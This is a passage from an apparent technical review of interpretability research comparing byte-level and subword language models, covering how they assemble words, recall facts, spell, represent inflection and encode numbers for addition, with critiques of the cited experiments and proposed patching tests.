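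| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | Layers 1–3 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | Layers 5–10 | Layers 11–17 |

If a byte model builds words earlier or later than GPT-2, the difference might therefore be due only to position encoding. Comparing models that share an architecture, such as those in TokSuite, avoids this problem.

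A simple probe can also distinguish successful splits from failed ones in early layers. The paper averaged the states for each group, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and scored new words by their position along it. In Llama2-7B at layer 2, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in natural text. (AUROC is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in natural text. The probe only had to separate the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth, which is easier than judging every word.

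All these experiments split words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole, so they measure how well a model undoes an unnatural split. A rare surname that the tokenizer always splits has no single-token version to compare it with, so the paper leaves open whether the same mechanism handles it.

### What the weights show

Some of this mechanism is visible without running the model on any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the small GPT-2, where the input at each position is simply a token vector e plus a position vector p. Apart from rescaling, the score that position i gives to position j is

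score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ

Here W combines the head's query and key weights, and b comes from a bias in the query. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ, depends only on the two tokens, so it can be calculated for every pair in the vocabulary.

For the token "iens", two of the twelve heads gave their highest score among all 50,257 tokens to "sap", which completes "sapiens". One of these, head 7, gave its second-highest score to "Al", as in "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text. Head 7 favoured frequent pairs most strongly, with an average AUROC of 0.88, while the lowest head had 0.29. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so together with the token-pair scores they lead the head to attend to tokens that are both close and likely to belong with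 the current one.

Head 7 also gave high scores to words that the tokenizer does not split. For "Jackson", its top scores included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", each of which the tokenizer keeps as a single token. The same head therefore seems suited to joining both the parts of a word and the parts of a name.

This analysis explains only the beginning of detokenization. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that two larger GPT-2 models did not close 80% of the gap until layer 7, even for two-piece words. Kamoda and colleagues also note that a whole-word token doesn't need to be combined with its neighbours, and the weights they studied don't explain how the model avoids doing so.

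The method would reveal less in a flat byte model. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion possible token pairs, many of which identify a word. A byte model has only 65,536 possible byte pairs, so its first layer can prefer an "o" before an "r" but cannot recognise "poor" from that pair. A researcher would have to examine later layers, whose inputs depend on the text. Hash embeddings are an exception because they give the first layer vectors for longer strings.

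### Facts at the end of a name

Explanations of how models recall facts assume that the model has already assembled the subject's name from its pieces. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) describes the usual account in three steps. The model first adds related facts to its representation of the subject, then passes information about the subject and the question to the last position in the prompt, and finally extracts the answer there. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work that found information about the Space Needle concentrated at "le", the last token of its name.

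These states can contain a lot of information. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) converted the subject's state into scores for vocabulary entries. In GPT-2, the state for "Iron Man" produced high scores for "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". Neither word alone would suggest "Ultron", so the model had evidently combined "iron" and "man".

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* suggests why this information appears at the end. After "Space", the text could still continue with "Jam" or "Station", so facts about Seattle aren't clearly relevant until a left-to-right model reaches "Needle". The same reasoning applies to bytes, but the facts may not appear at the last byte. After "The Space Needl", the final "e" is almost certain, so a byte model could start adding facts before it. With a name like "John", the model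 might not add them until the following space. An experiment on bytes should therefore patch every position from the point where the name becomes identifiable to the first byte after the name.

ByT5 would be a natural model for this experiment because *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* tested mT5, its subword counterpart. In mT5, as in the other models, information about the subject mattered most to the last position in later layers. But information from the rest of the prompt had both an early and a late peak, whereas in the English GPT models it came before the subject information. A researcher who compared ByT5 with GPT-2 could therefore mistake a feature of the mT5 design for an effect of bytes.

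### Subword models that read single characters

Subword models can also build words from much smaller pieces than they usually receive. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three of them multiple-choice questions one character at a time, without any further training. They looked for the normal tokens inside the models by comparing the state h at each character with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary:

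p_j = softmax(W_embed · h_j)

A token counts as recovered in a layer if it is among the five highest-scoring entries at any character. The recovery score is the number of recovered tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the normally tokenized text. For example, if "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens, including the question mark, and four of them are recovered, the score is 80%.

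This measure is generous because twenty characters provide up to 100 candidates, and a token can count as recovered even if it appears far from its own letters. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the candidates from each token's own characters, and their main conclusions did not change. The table gives results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with the recovery score from each model's best layer.

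| Model | Accuracy on normal tokens | Change on characters, in points | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so a model's highest recovery score does not predict how much accuracy it keeps. The layers where recovery happens may explain part of this. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered only about a quarter there and most of the rest in middle to late layers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens early and lost less accuracy. Long tokens were usually harder to recover, especially for Qwen, whose score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for those with five or more characters.

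To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues took the output vector w of each normal token and subtracted that direction from the states at the token's characters:

h ← h − (h · w) w

If w has length 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points along w. They did this in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in early layers but changed little when they started in later ones. In Llama, removing even the small group of words recovered early did considerable damage.

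The models therefore seem to need word information early, but starting the removal earlier also interferes with more layers, and the main results don't include a comparison with removing unrelated directions. Qwen2.5-7B also has separate input and output vectors, so the direction removed is not the one used to detect a word.

To test how letters combine, Yang and colleagues also blocked attention only between characters that belong to the same normal token. Blocking it from an early layer onwards greatly reduced accuracy, while starting later had a much smaller effect. Blocking it only in the first five layers consistently lowered recovery scores in all three models. The second test is stronger evidence about timing because it blocked a small, fixed number of layers. As in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, the models need early attention between the pieces of a word.

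But these models learned language from subword tokens. Their later layers had already learned to use a vector for "gas" before anyone gave them "g", "a" and "s", so rebuilding that vector lets them reuse what they learned. The input table of a model trained on bytes has a row for each byte but none for "gas", so the model has no such vector to rebuild and the recovery score can't be calculated for it. Yang and colleagues leave byte-level tokenization to future work.

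### Averaging the late layers of BYTE-1B

The main intervention on a model trained on bytes is the one in which Wang and colleagues made a block of BYTE-1B's layers work on averaged spans of text. The procedure has four steps:

1. A smaller BYTE model with 200 million parameters computes the loss at each byte of the prompt, −ln p(byte i | earlier bytes). A new span starts wherever the loss exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set so that there are about a quarter as many spans as bytes.
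2. Just before the chosen block of layers, the states h in each span P_j are averaged into one: z_j = (1/|P_j|) Σ h_i, where the sum runs over the bytes i in P_j.
3. The block processes only these averages and produces an update Δ_j for each span.
4. Each byte gets back its original state plus an update: ĥ_i = h_i + Δ_j, where j is the latest span that has ended by byte i.

Suppose the spans in "the cat sat" are "the", "cat" and "sat", with each space belonging to the word before it. The letters of "cat" receive the update from "the" because their own span hasn't ended. The space after "cat" is the first byte to receive the update from "cat". This rule prevents a byte from receiving information about later letters.

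When layers 21 to 27 worked on averages and layer 28 returned to individual bytes, BYTE-1B's scores held up on tests of general knowledge, spelling and image understanding. SUBWORD-1B's scores fell when almost any block of layers worked on averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that BYTE has learned to collect local information in a way that lets later layers work on a shorter sequence.

The shortening applies only to the prompt. Each generated byte forms its own span, so the block still processes the answer one byte at a time. The result therefore concerns how much detail about the prompt the late layers need, and doesn't show that they can write text without processing individual bytes.

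### Why the comparison is unequal

The two models did not have to summarise equal amounts of text. Four bytes make up roughly one subword token, but four subword tokens contain about 18 bytes, or around three English words. For a prompt of 1,000 bytes, the figures are:

| | Positions before averaging | Positions after averaging | Bytes per averaged position |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYTE-1B | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
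| SUBWORD-1B | About 219 | About 55 | About 18 |

Even after averaging, BYTE has more positions than SUBWORD normally uses. BYTE's success suggests that its late layers can work at about the resolution of subword tokens, while SUBWORD's failure suggests that it can't work with one state for every three words. Either model could work at the finer resolution and fail at the coarser one. A fairer comparison would also average BYTE over about 18 bytes.

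The procedure adds each update to the original byte state, so an update of zero would leave every byte's state unchanged from layer 20 to layer 28. BYTE might therefore score well because the averages contain what layers 21 to 27 need, or because those layers contribute little to the prompt's representation. Skipping these layers for the prompt would separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report this control. If scores stayed near normal without these layers, the experiment would provide no evidence that the averaged states are useful.

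The original states matter especially for the spelling tests. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that pure byte models consistently beat models that group bytes into words at manipulating characters, mainly because of attention between bytes. BYTE has 20 layers of this byte-level processing before the averaging begins, and it gets the original states back afterwards. Its good spelling scores therefore don't show that the averages preserve the letters.

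BYTE's training also included an early four-byte stage that SUBWORD's did not. This stage may explain why BYTE tolerates averaging, although it averaged input vectors rather than states deep in the network. A BYTE model trained without this stage would provide a better test.

It is also uncertain whether the spans have anything to do with words. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the intervention with uniform four-byte spans, which would cut through words at arbitrary places. If these worked equally well, the late layers would only need neighbouring bytes to have similar or redundant states. An average also doesn't show where in the span the information was. Using only the state at the last byte of each span would test more directly whether BYTE gathers information about a word there, as its attention during copying suggests.

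With averaging, BYTE's performance began to recover only for blocks that started around layer 17. If BYTE finished building words in the first 30% of its layers, as the subword models did, averaging might be expected to work from about layer 9. BYTE may need many more layers to turn letters into words. It could also have built words earlier and continued to use individual bytes for other purposes, or its earlier layers may be less able to cope with an unfamiliar kind of input.

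### Repair or general step

Detokenization in subword models partly recovers usual tokens from unusual splits. For example, a model can turn "po" and "or" into something close to its vector for "poor". Rebuilding usual tokens from single characters also reverses an unusual split, but one with more pieces. A byte model has no usual split to restore, so there is no reason to expect it to have this part of the mechanism.

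Combining symbols whose meaning depends on the whole string is more general than rejoining words the tokenizer has split. Subword models do this for "Iron Man", even though the tokenizer leaves both words whole. A byte model that answers questions about cats has to do it for "cat", because no single letter indicates an animal and changing one gives "car" or "cut". In this sense, byte models need word building even more than subword models do, which fits Xue and colleagues' expectation that ByT5 would keep a kind of lexicon in its layers.

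This argument supports the idea that byte models build words with a similar algorithm, but it doesn't show which components they use. A byte model could spread a word's representation over several positions instead of gathering it at the last one. It could also use many layers or a convolution where Llama2-7B relies mainly on attention and an MLP in layer 1. The BYTE-1B experiment is too confounded to distinguish between these possibilities.

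*Inside the LLM Word Factory* also used a measure that doesn't require a single-token version of the word, which allows a more direct test. The paper patched attention from one ordinary run into another and measured how far the final state moved towards that of the source run. Researchers could do the same in TokSuite's byte model with words such as "poor" and "door", patching at the final "r" and at the following space. For comparison, they could change a letter the same distance back but on the other side of a space. If attention had a much larger effect within a word than across the space, as it did in Llama2-7B, the model would be treating words as units even though no tokenizer had marked them.

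## Spelling and inflection

A subword model that reads "there" as one token has to recover the letters from a single vector to spell the word or change one of its letters. A byte model can skip this step, so tokenization should clearly matter for spelling.

The effect of tokenization on inflection is harder to predict than its effect on spelling. Inflection changes a word's form to mark number, tense, case or gender, as in "walk" and "walked". Models with and without tokenizers both need it to write grammatical text, but they may handle it differently.

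### Swapping letters

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests how well subword models handle the letters in their tokens. In some tasks, a model must spell a word or put a spelled-out word back together. In others, it must insert, delete, replace or swap letters. These letter-editing tasks also have a version with whole words in a sentence, which shows whether the model can follow the instruction.

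The models had 7 to 132 billion parameters and were given four examples of each task, with no training on the benchmark. They spelled common English words well but did much worse when they had to change the letters. Command-R+ scored 72.8 points higher at inserting words than at inserting letters. Edman and colleagues expected character-level models to do better, but they knew of none that could follow instructions.

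Wang and colleagues later ran this comparison with BYTE and SUBWORD, after fine-tuning both on data that included CUTE-style tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 1B models.

| Task | SUBWORD, real words | SUBWORD, random strings | BYTE, real words | BYTE, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 68.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Inverse spelling | 78.3 | 95.6 | 100 | 100 |
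| Inserting letters | 23.2 | 92.2 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Deleting letters | 32.2 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Replacing letters | 25.3 | 89.7 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Swapping letters | 9.6 | 73.1 | 99.6 | 100 |

SUBWORD almost always failed to swap letters in real words, but it swapped whole words in a sentence correctly 97.5% of the time, so it had evidently learned how to swap.

The results on random strings suggest that the tokenizer is the cause. These strings consist of consonants, as in "fxqg", and a vocabulary built from frequent strings has no single token for them. With the tokenizers that Edman and colleagues tested, random strings averaged 1.6 characters per token, and the real words averaged 5.4. SUBWORD uses a different tokenizer, but it should also break random strings into short pieces. The same model with the same instruction therefore did far better when its tokens were close to single letters.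 If it had failed to learn the task, it would have done badly on both kinds of string.

BYTE-1B's extra training computation doesn't explain the gap. The smallest BYTE model, with 200 million parameters, swapped letters in real words with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for SUBWORD-3B. SUBWORD-3B was trained with about six times as much computation as the small BYTE model, by the formula Wang and colleagues use.

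In spelling, the model reads a whole word and writes separate letters, so the hard part is reading the token. In inverse spelling, it reads separate letters and has to find the tokens that spell the word. SUBWORD scored 31 points lower on real words than on random strings in spelling and 17 points lower in inverse spelling. The vocabulary therefore seems to make both reading tokens and finding the right ones to write harder. Changing the letters of a real word requires both steps, which may be why those scores are lowest.

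These behavioural scores, from models trained on similar tasks, show that letter manipulation depends on tokenization, but they don't identify a circuit in either model. BYTE could score near 100% on swapping letters either by copying the word one byte at a time and substituting where needed, or by using a representation of the whole word.

### How subword models recover letters

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for information about a token's letters inside four subword models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They tested each model only on its lowercase tokens of at least five letters that were whole words or word beginnings. Given a few examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9%.

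The first experiment used probes trained to predict each of a token's first five letters from its input vector. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The models themselves named those later letters much more accurately, so they must use information that the probes could not extract from the input vector.

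The input vector still determines the spelling, because it identifies the token and each token has only one spelling. But Hiraoka and Inui tested each probe on tokens it had not seen in training, so it could succeed only where tokens with similar spellings have similar vectors. The models could have learned each token's spelling separately, much as they learn the capital of each country. A probe trained on other tokens could not recover spellings learned this way.

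The next experiment used a probe at different layers to predict the next letter as the model spelled a word. After "token : t o", for example, the probe tried to predict "k" from the model's state at "o". Accuracy was moderate in early layers, then dropped, and later rose sharply. In LLaMA3-8B, the rise came a little before the halfway point. In three of the four models, all except Amber, attention to the original token peaked in the same layer as the rise.

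These results suggest that attention brings information from the original token to the position where the model writes the next letter. They do not show where the model stores the spelling. The state at "o" must represent "k" before the model can write it, so the probe may only have detected when that representation appeared.

Hiraoka and Inui also ablated neurons in LLaMA3-8B, removing the 100 most influential ones for each letter position. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and more from the third onwards. This is causal evidence that those neurons contribute to spelling, but without a comparison ablation of 100 other neurons, it is hard to tell how specific the effect is.

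A byte model can spell "there" by copying each letter from its own position, without a stored spelling, but it may still learn one. During copying, BYTE-1B's attention concentrated near the ends of words. A model that copies a whole word from its last letter has to turn its state at that letter back into the full spelling, so it would need a step similar to the one in subword models, even though the letters are available in its input.

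Activation patching could separate the two methods. While a byte model spells "cat", a researcher would replace the state at the final "t" with the one from a run on "cut". If the model wrote "c u t", it would be using information about the vowel stored at the end of the word. If it still wrote "c a t", but patching the state at "a" changed the answer, it would be copying from each letter's position. The result could differ between layers, so the test should cover every layer.

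### Inflection in mT5 and ByT5

In a subword vocabulary, "run" and "running" can be separate entries, and nothing in the tokenizer marks them as related. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared input vectors in six subword models and found that the tokens closest to a given word were mostly the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all such variants, and none was "running", "runner" or "ran". Subword models may therefore have to connect many inflected forms in their layers, as byte models do.

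Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, compared how well probes could read inflection from mT5 and from ByT5, its byte-level counterpart. They used 43 tasks in 17 languages, covering number, case, gender and tense. Each task had 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples. The experiment had three steps:

1. They ran a whole sentence through the model without changing its weights.
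2. They took the state at the last subword or byte of the target word, in every layer.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict a property of the word, such as singular or plural, from that state.

In the last layer, average accuracy was 82.57% for mT5 and 82.86% for ByT5. With simpler linear probes, it was 80.37% and 80.61%, respectively. Differences this small could easily be noise, especially since Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

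The two models differed more in their early layers. Accuracy in mT5 was already fairly high at the input vectors, while in ByT5 it started lower and rose considerably afterwards. Dang and colleagues conclude that ByT5 needs more layers to reach a similar level. This is expected because ByT5's input vector at the last position identifies only one letter, while mT5's identifies a subword that may be the whole word. But comparing the models by depth is imprecise, since ByT5 also has wider layers and divides them differently between encoder and decoder.

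In both models, the representation of a word's last piece predicted inflection more accurately than an average over all its pieces. In ByT5, averaging reduced accuracy from 82.86% to 76.40%. This fits the idea that a byte model gathers information about a word at its end, as subword models do during detokenization. However, many languages mark inflection at the end of the word anyway. The final "s" of "dogs" strongly suggests that the word is plural, even before any layer has combined the letters.

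### Large differences behind similar averages

The near-equal averages hide some very uneven results:

| Task | Classes | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 2 | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| Turkish case | 7 | 95.6% | 72.9% |
| Hindi case | 2 | 13.0% | 81.6% |
| Russian gender | 3 | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Russian tense | 3 | 92.5% | 9.6% |

Guessing among three equally likely classes would be right about 33% of the time, so even a probe that learned nothing should score much higher than 8.5% or 9.6%. Scores this low suggest a fault in the training or the labels, and are therefore poor evidence that either model lacks the information.

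In six of the 43 tasks, at least one model scored below this kind of uniform guessing. Excluding these tasks changes the averages to 89.7% for mT5 and 86.7% for ByT5. This exclusion was chosen after the results were known, so it doesn't establish that mT5 is better. But it shows that the original averages are close partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of inflection. Dang and colleagues report that ByT5 scores lower than mT5 on tense, at 72.4% against 80.3%. Without the Russian task, ByT5 would score higher, at about 82.6% against 78.1%. The results for grammatical number are more reliable, since both models averaged about 94% and had no scores below chance.

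A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats this comparison or adds interventions on a byte-level model, though one may exist. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the closest recent work, but it covers only subword models. It probed 25 models, including mT5, across six languages. Linear probes predicted inflection with over 90% accuracy at most depths in most of the languages, and accuracy was slightly lower in Turkish. Inflection therefore seems to be a stable property of subword models, which would be a useful baseline for new tests on byte-level models.

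### What probes can establish

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising words. If it has seen "walked" with the label "past tense" often enough, it can give the right answer whenever it recognises "walked", even if the model doesn't represent tense separately. Li and Subramani checked for this by giving each word form a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

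A probe that only memorises words should do about equally well on both sets and so have selectivity near zero. For inflection, selectivity was about 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", were highly accurate in early layers, but their selectivity stayed near zero. Accuracy alone would have made both properties look well represented.

Dang and colleagues used a different control, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The same probes reached 77.5% accuracy on these vectors, only about five points below mT5 and ByT5. FastText builds its vectors partly from strings of letters within the word, so spelling and general word statistics may account for much of the accuracy. The mT5 and ByT5 results therefore do not show how much the models' own layers contribute.

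Li and Subramani also changed the models' internal states. For example, they calculated the average difference between the states for past-tense forms and "-ing" forms, then added it to the state for "jumped". This usually made the probe classify the word as an "-ing" form, but they did not check whether the model's own predictions changed. In some models, the intervention worked less well in middle layers where probe accuracy remained high, so accuracy is an unreliable guide even to how easily one can change the probe's classification.

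The comparison of mT5 and ByT5 therefore supports only the claim that probes can read similar grammatical properties from both models, at somewhat different depths. The models could still compute those properties differently. For a common word such as "men", mT5 could learn an input vector for the token that already marks it as plural. ByT5 has to combine at least the "m", "e" and "n" to distinguish the word from "man". A probe could then find the same property at the end of the word in both models, although only ByT5 had to assemble it from letters.

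### A causal test of inflection

"Man" and "men" would be a good pair for testing inflection in a byte model. They have the same length and both end in "n", so the final letter does not show whether the word is plural. In a flat model without hash embeddings, the input vector at "n" is also the same for both words.

A researcher could give a byte-level model "The men near the door" and measure its preference for "are" over "is". Patching in the state at "n" from "The man near the door" should shift the preference towards "is" if that state carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. Because the input at "n" is the same in both sentences, this information must have come from earlier in the word. In a subword model, the same experiment would patch the single token "men". Similar effects in both models would be better evidence of a shared algorithm than similar probe scores,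 though the models could still use different attention heads to carry it out.

A separate test is needed for how a model writes inflected forms, measured at the first byte where the candidates differ, as with the names in IOI. After "Yesterday she", a byte model can write "walk" before it chooses between "walked" and "walks", but it has to choose between "went" and "goes" at the first letter. In a byte model, a tense circuit described as acting just before the verb could therefore act partway through the word, at a point that depends on the verb.

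## Numbers and addition

Llama 3's vocabulary has a token for every integer from 0 to 999, so the model receives 347 as one vector, while a byte model receives the digits 3, 4 and 7 separately. Researchers have found that subword models' vectors for these integers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and that some models use such patterns to add. The usual way of finding the patterns requires one vector per integer, which most byte models don't have.

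### Patterns that repeat every ten numbers

The Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. If v(n) is the input vector for the integer n, the component with period T is

F_T = (1/√1000) · Σ for n = 0 to 999 of v(n) · exp(−2πi n/T)

The exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine wave that repeat every T numbers. The squared length of F_T is the power at that period.

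Suppose v(n) is a single value, 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. For T = 2 the wave also alternates between 1 and −1, so every product is 1 and the sum is 1,000. The power is therefore 1,000²/1,000, or 1,000. At all other periods in the transform, the products cancel and the power is zero. If v(n) were instead the last digit of n, power would appear at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. Components with periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore all carry information about the last digit.

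Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with these three periods in the number embeddings of many models. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260 and studied how it adds. Every answer was a single token, and the model got 99.74% of new sums right.

For 15 + 93, the researchers converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for possible answers. Some outputs raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers with a certain remainder, such as the even numbers in the case of the layer 33 MLP. Together, these identify the answer, since only one number between 104 and 112 ends in 8. Removing the long-period components from attention or the short-period ones from the MLPs did not reduce accuracy, so attention seems to handle mainly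 remainders and the MLPs mainly approximate size.

The same network trained from random weights was less accurate and showed no periodic components. When it was instead given number embeddings from a pretrained model at the start of training, it reached perfect accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that the mechanism carries over to byte-level models, because the embeddings that made it easy to learn belong to tokens that each represent an entire number.

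### Adding angles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes one way to add with periodic components. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) calls it the Clock algorithm and reports evidence for it in three subword models. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding the angles adds the numbers. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the angle for 2. This is the last digit of 12. A network can add angles by multiplying and subtracting their coordinates:

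cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) had already found this kind of computation in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. In the language models, circles with different periods combine with a measure of the number's size to form a helix. In the model the later paper examines most closely, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b at the last position, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

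The periods seem to come from decimal notation rather than the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition it uses for plain sums, even though months repeat every 12. Patching between the two kinds of prompt had predictable results. Byte models also receive numbers in decimal, so this part of the finding could still hold if the tokenizer changes.

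### A spike is not enough

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks in the power, or Fourier spikes, at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings. The spikes appeared even without a model, in a count of how often each number token occurs in the training text.

The team then tested whether a linear probe could predict a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. They trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer, and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

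κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

| Source of the number vectors | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Counts of number tokens | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |

A κ of 85% for T = 10 means that the probe predicted the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. Most layers in BYTE are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the result for Gated DeltaNet suggests that this architecture alone does not prevent a model from learning remainders that a probe can read.

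Fu and colleagues separated the two properties by changing the training text. When they replaced each number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, a transformer trained on the altered text had the same spikes, but probe accuracy fell to chance. When they kept realistic runs of numbers but moved them into unrelated documents, κ for T = 10 fell from 85% to 29%. The frequencies of the numbers are therefore enough to produce spikes, while readable remainders depend on which numbers appear in which contexts.

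Their theorem explains how the two can come apart. Let Φ_T be the total power at T, T/2, T/3 and so on, down to T/(T − 1). The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T is zero, a linear probe cannot predict the remainder better than chance.
- For any amount of power C and any margin ε above zero, there are embeddings with Φ_T greater than C on which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

Power at the right periods is thus necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover the remainder. The necessity claim applies to probes fitted by ordinary logistic regression, as these were. When Φ_T is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, so the fitted probe learns nothing, but a hand-picked linear rule could still beat chance slightly.

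The proof of the second part covers a simple case, the number line itself. The embeddings v(n) = n and v(n) = n mod 10 have the same Φ_10. A linear probe can read the last digit perfectly from n mod 10. Its accuracy on n cannot exceed 10.9%, because it can only cut the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each, while the last digits run through 100 cycles.

The number line has no visible spike, however, because the neighbouring periods are about as strong. A noisy last digit is a better example. If v(n) were the last digit of n plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the power at period 10 would be about 27 times that of its neighbours, yet the best linear rule would identify the digit correctly only about 14% of the time. The Fourier transform averages out the noise over a thousand numbers, but a probe has to classify one number at a time. Similarly, the LSTM had more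 power at period 10 than the transformer, but its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the classes overlapped.

Matching spectra in a byte model and a subword model would therefore be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since the spectrum of a table of word counts would match too. Being able to read remainders from a model is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found last digits and period-10 components in several recent open models during counting tasks. Interventions showed that these features were mostly not causal, with one exception in Gemma 4 26B.

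### When a number takes more than one token

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers with about 300 million parameters only on addition. Each model started from random weights, was trained on 3 billion tokens and learned only from its errors on the answer. The team used two methods for adjusting the weights, the optimizers Muon and AdamW, and ran each with two random seeds.

| | Numbers of up to nine digits | Numbers of up to three digits |
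|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | One to three | One |
| Training problems | Sampled from a vast range | About 500,000, seen roughly 1,000 times each |
| Accuracy on new sums | Near perfect in every run | Depended on optimizer and seed |
| κ for T = 2, 5 and 10 | Near 100% | Near 0 |
| Last digit read from a circle | 84% | 11% |

With three-digit numbers, training with Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. One AdamW run suddenly learned to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. So it appears that a model can learn addition without readable remainders in its number embeddings.

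Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how long sums wrap around. In 347,800 + 231,500, the last three digits add up to 1,300, but the answer token is "300" and the 1 carries over. Each group of three digits follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

This forces the model to treat numbers 1,000 apart as equivalent, which suits representing them as points on a circle. The short sums never exceed 999, so nothing wraps around. The long and short problems also differ in range and number, but another experiment held the range fixed, using six-digit addition. Remainders were readable when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit pieces, but not when it kept most six-digit numbers whole. However, the second tokenizer needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each appears far less often, which may explain part of the failure.

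For a model that reads single digits, the rule becomes c = (a + b + carry) mod 10. Sums wrap around at every digit, so by the same argument a byte model should be even more likely to arrange digits on a circle. But wrapping does not always have this effect. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in other bases, and could read out remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15 but none in base 16. They suggest that a model can benefit from separate smaller circles only if the base splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 10 splits into 2 and 5.

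### Where a byte model could represent 347

A flat byte model such as ByT5 has ten digit vectors instead of a thousand number vectors. Searching these ten for periodic patterns reveals little, because so few values are easy to fit. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) fitted six Fourier terms to values for the digits 0 to 9 in a small multiplication model and explained a median of 85% to 99% of the variation. But six terms would explain more than half of the variation in ten random values, and ten terms would fit any ten values perfectly.

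Unlike the other byte-level models, BLT has hash embeddings for strings of three bytes, so when it reaches the 7 in "347", it looks up a trained vector for the whole string. A researcher could run the original Fourier analysis on these vectors, although some are shared by unrelated strings.

In other byte models, the number as a whole can only appear in a hidden state. This could be the state at the last digit or at the "+" or space that follows. At the 3, a model that reads from left to right cannot determine whether the digit stands for 3, 30 or 300 because, as with names, only the character after the number shows where it ends.

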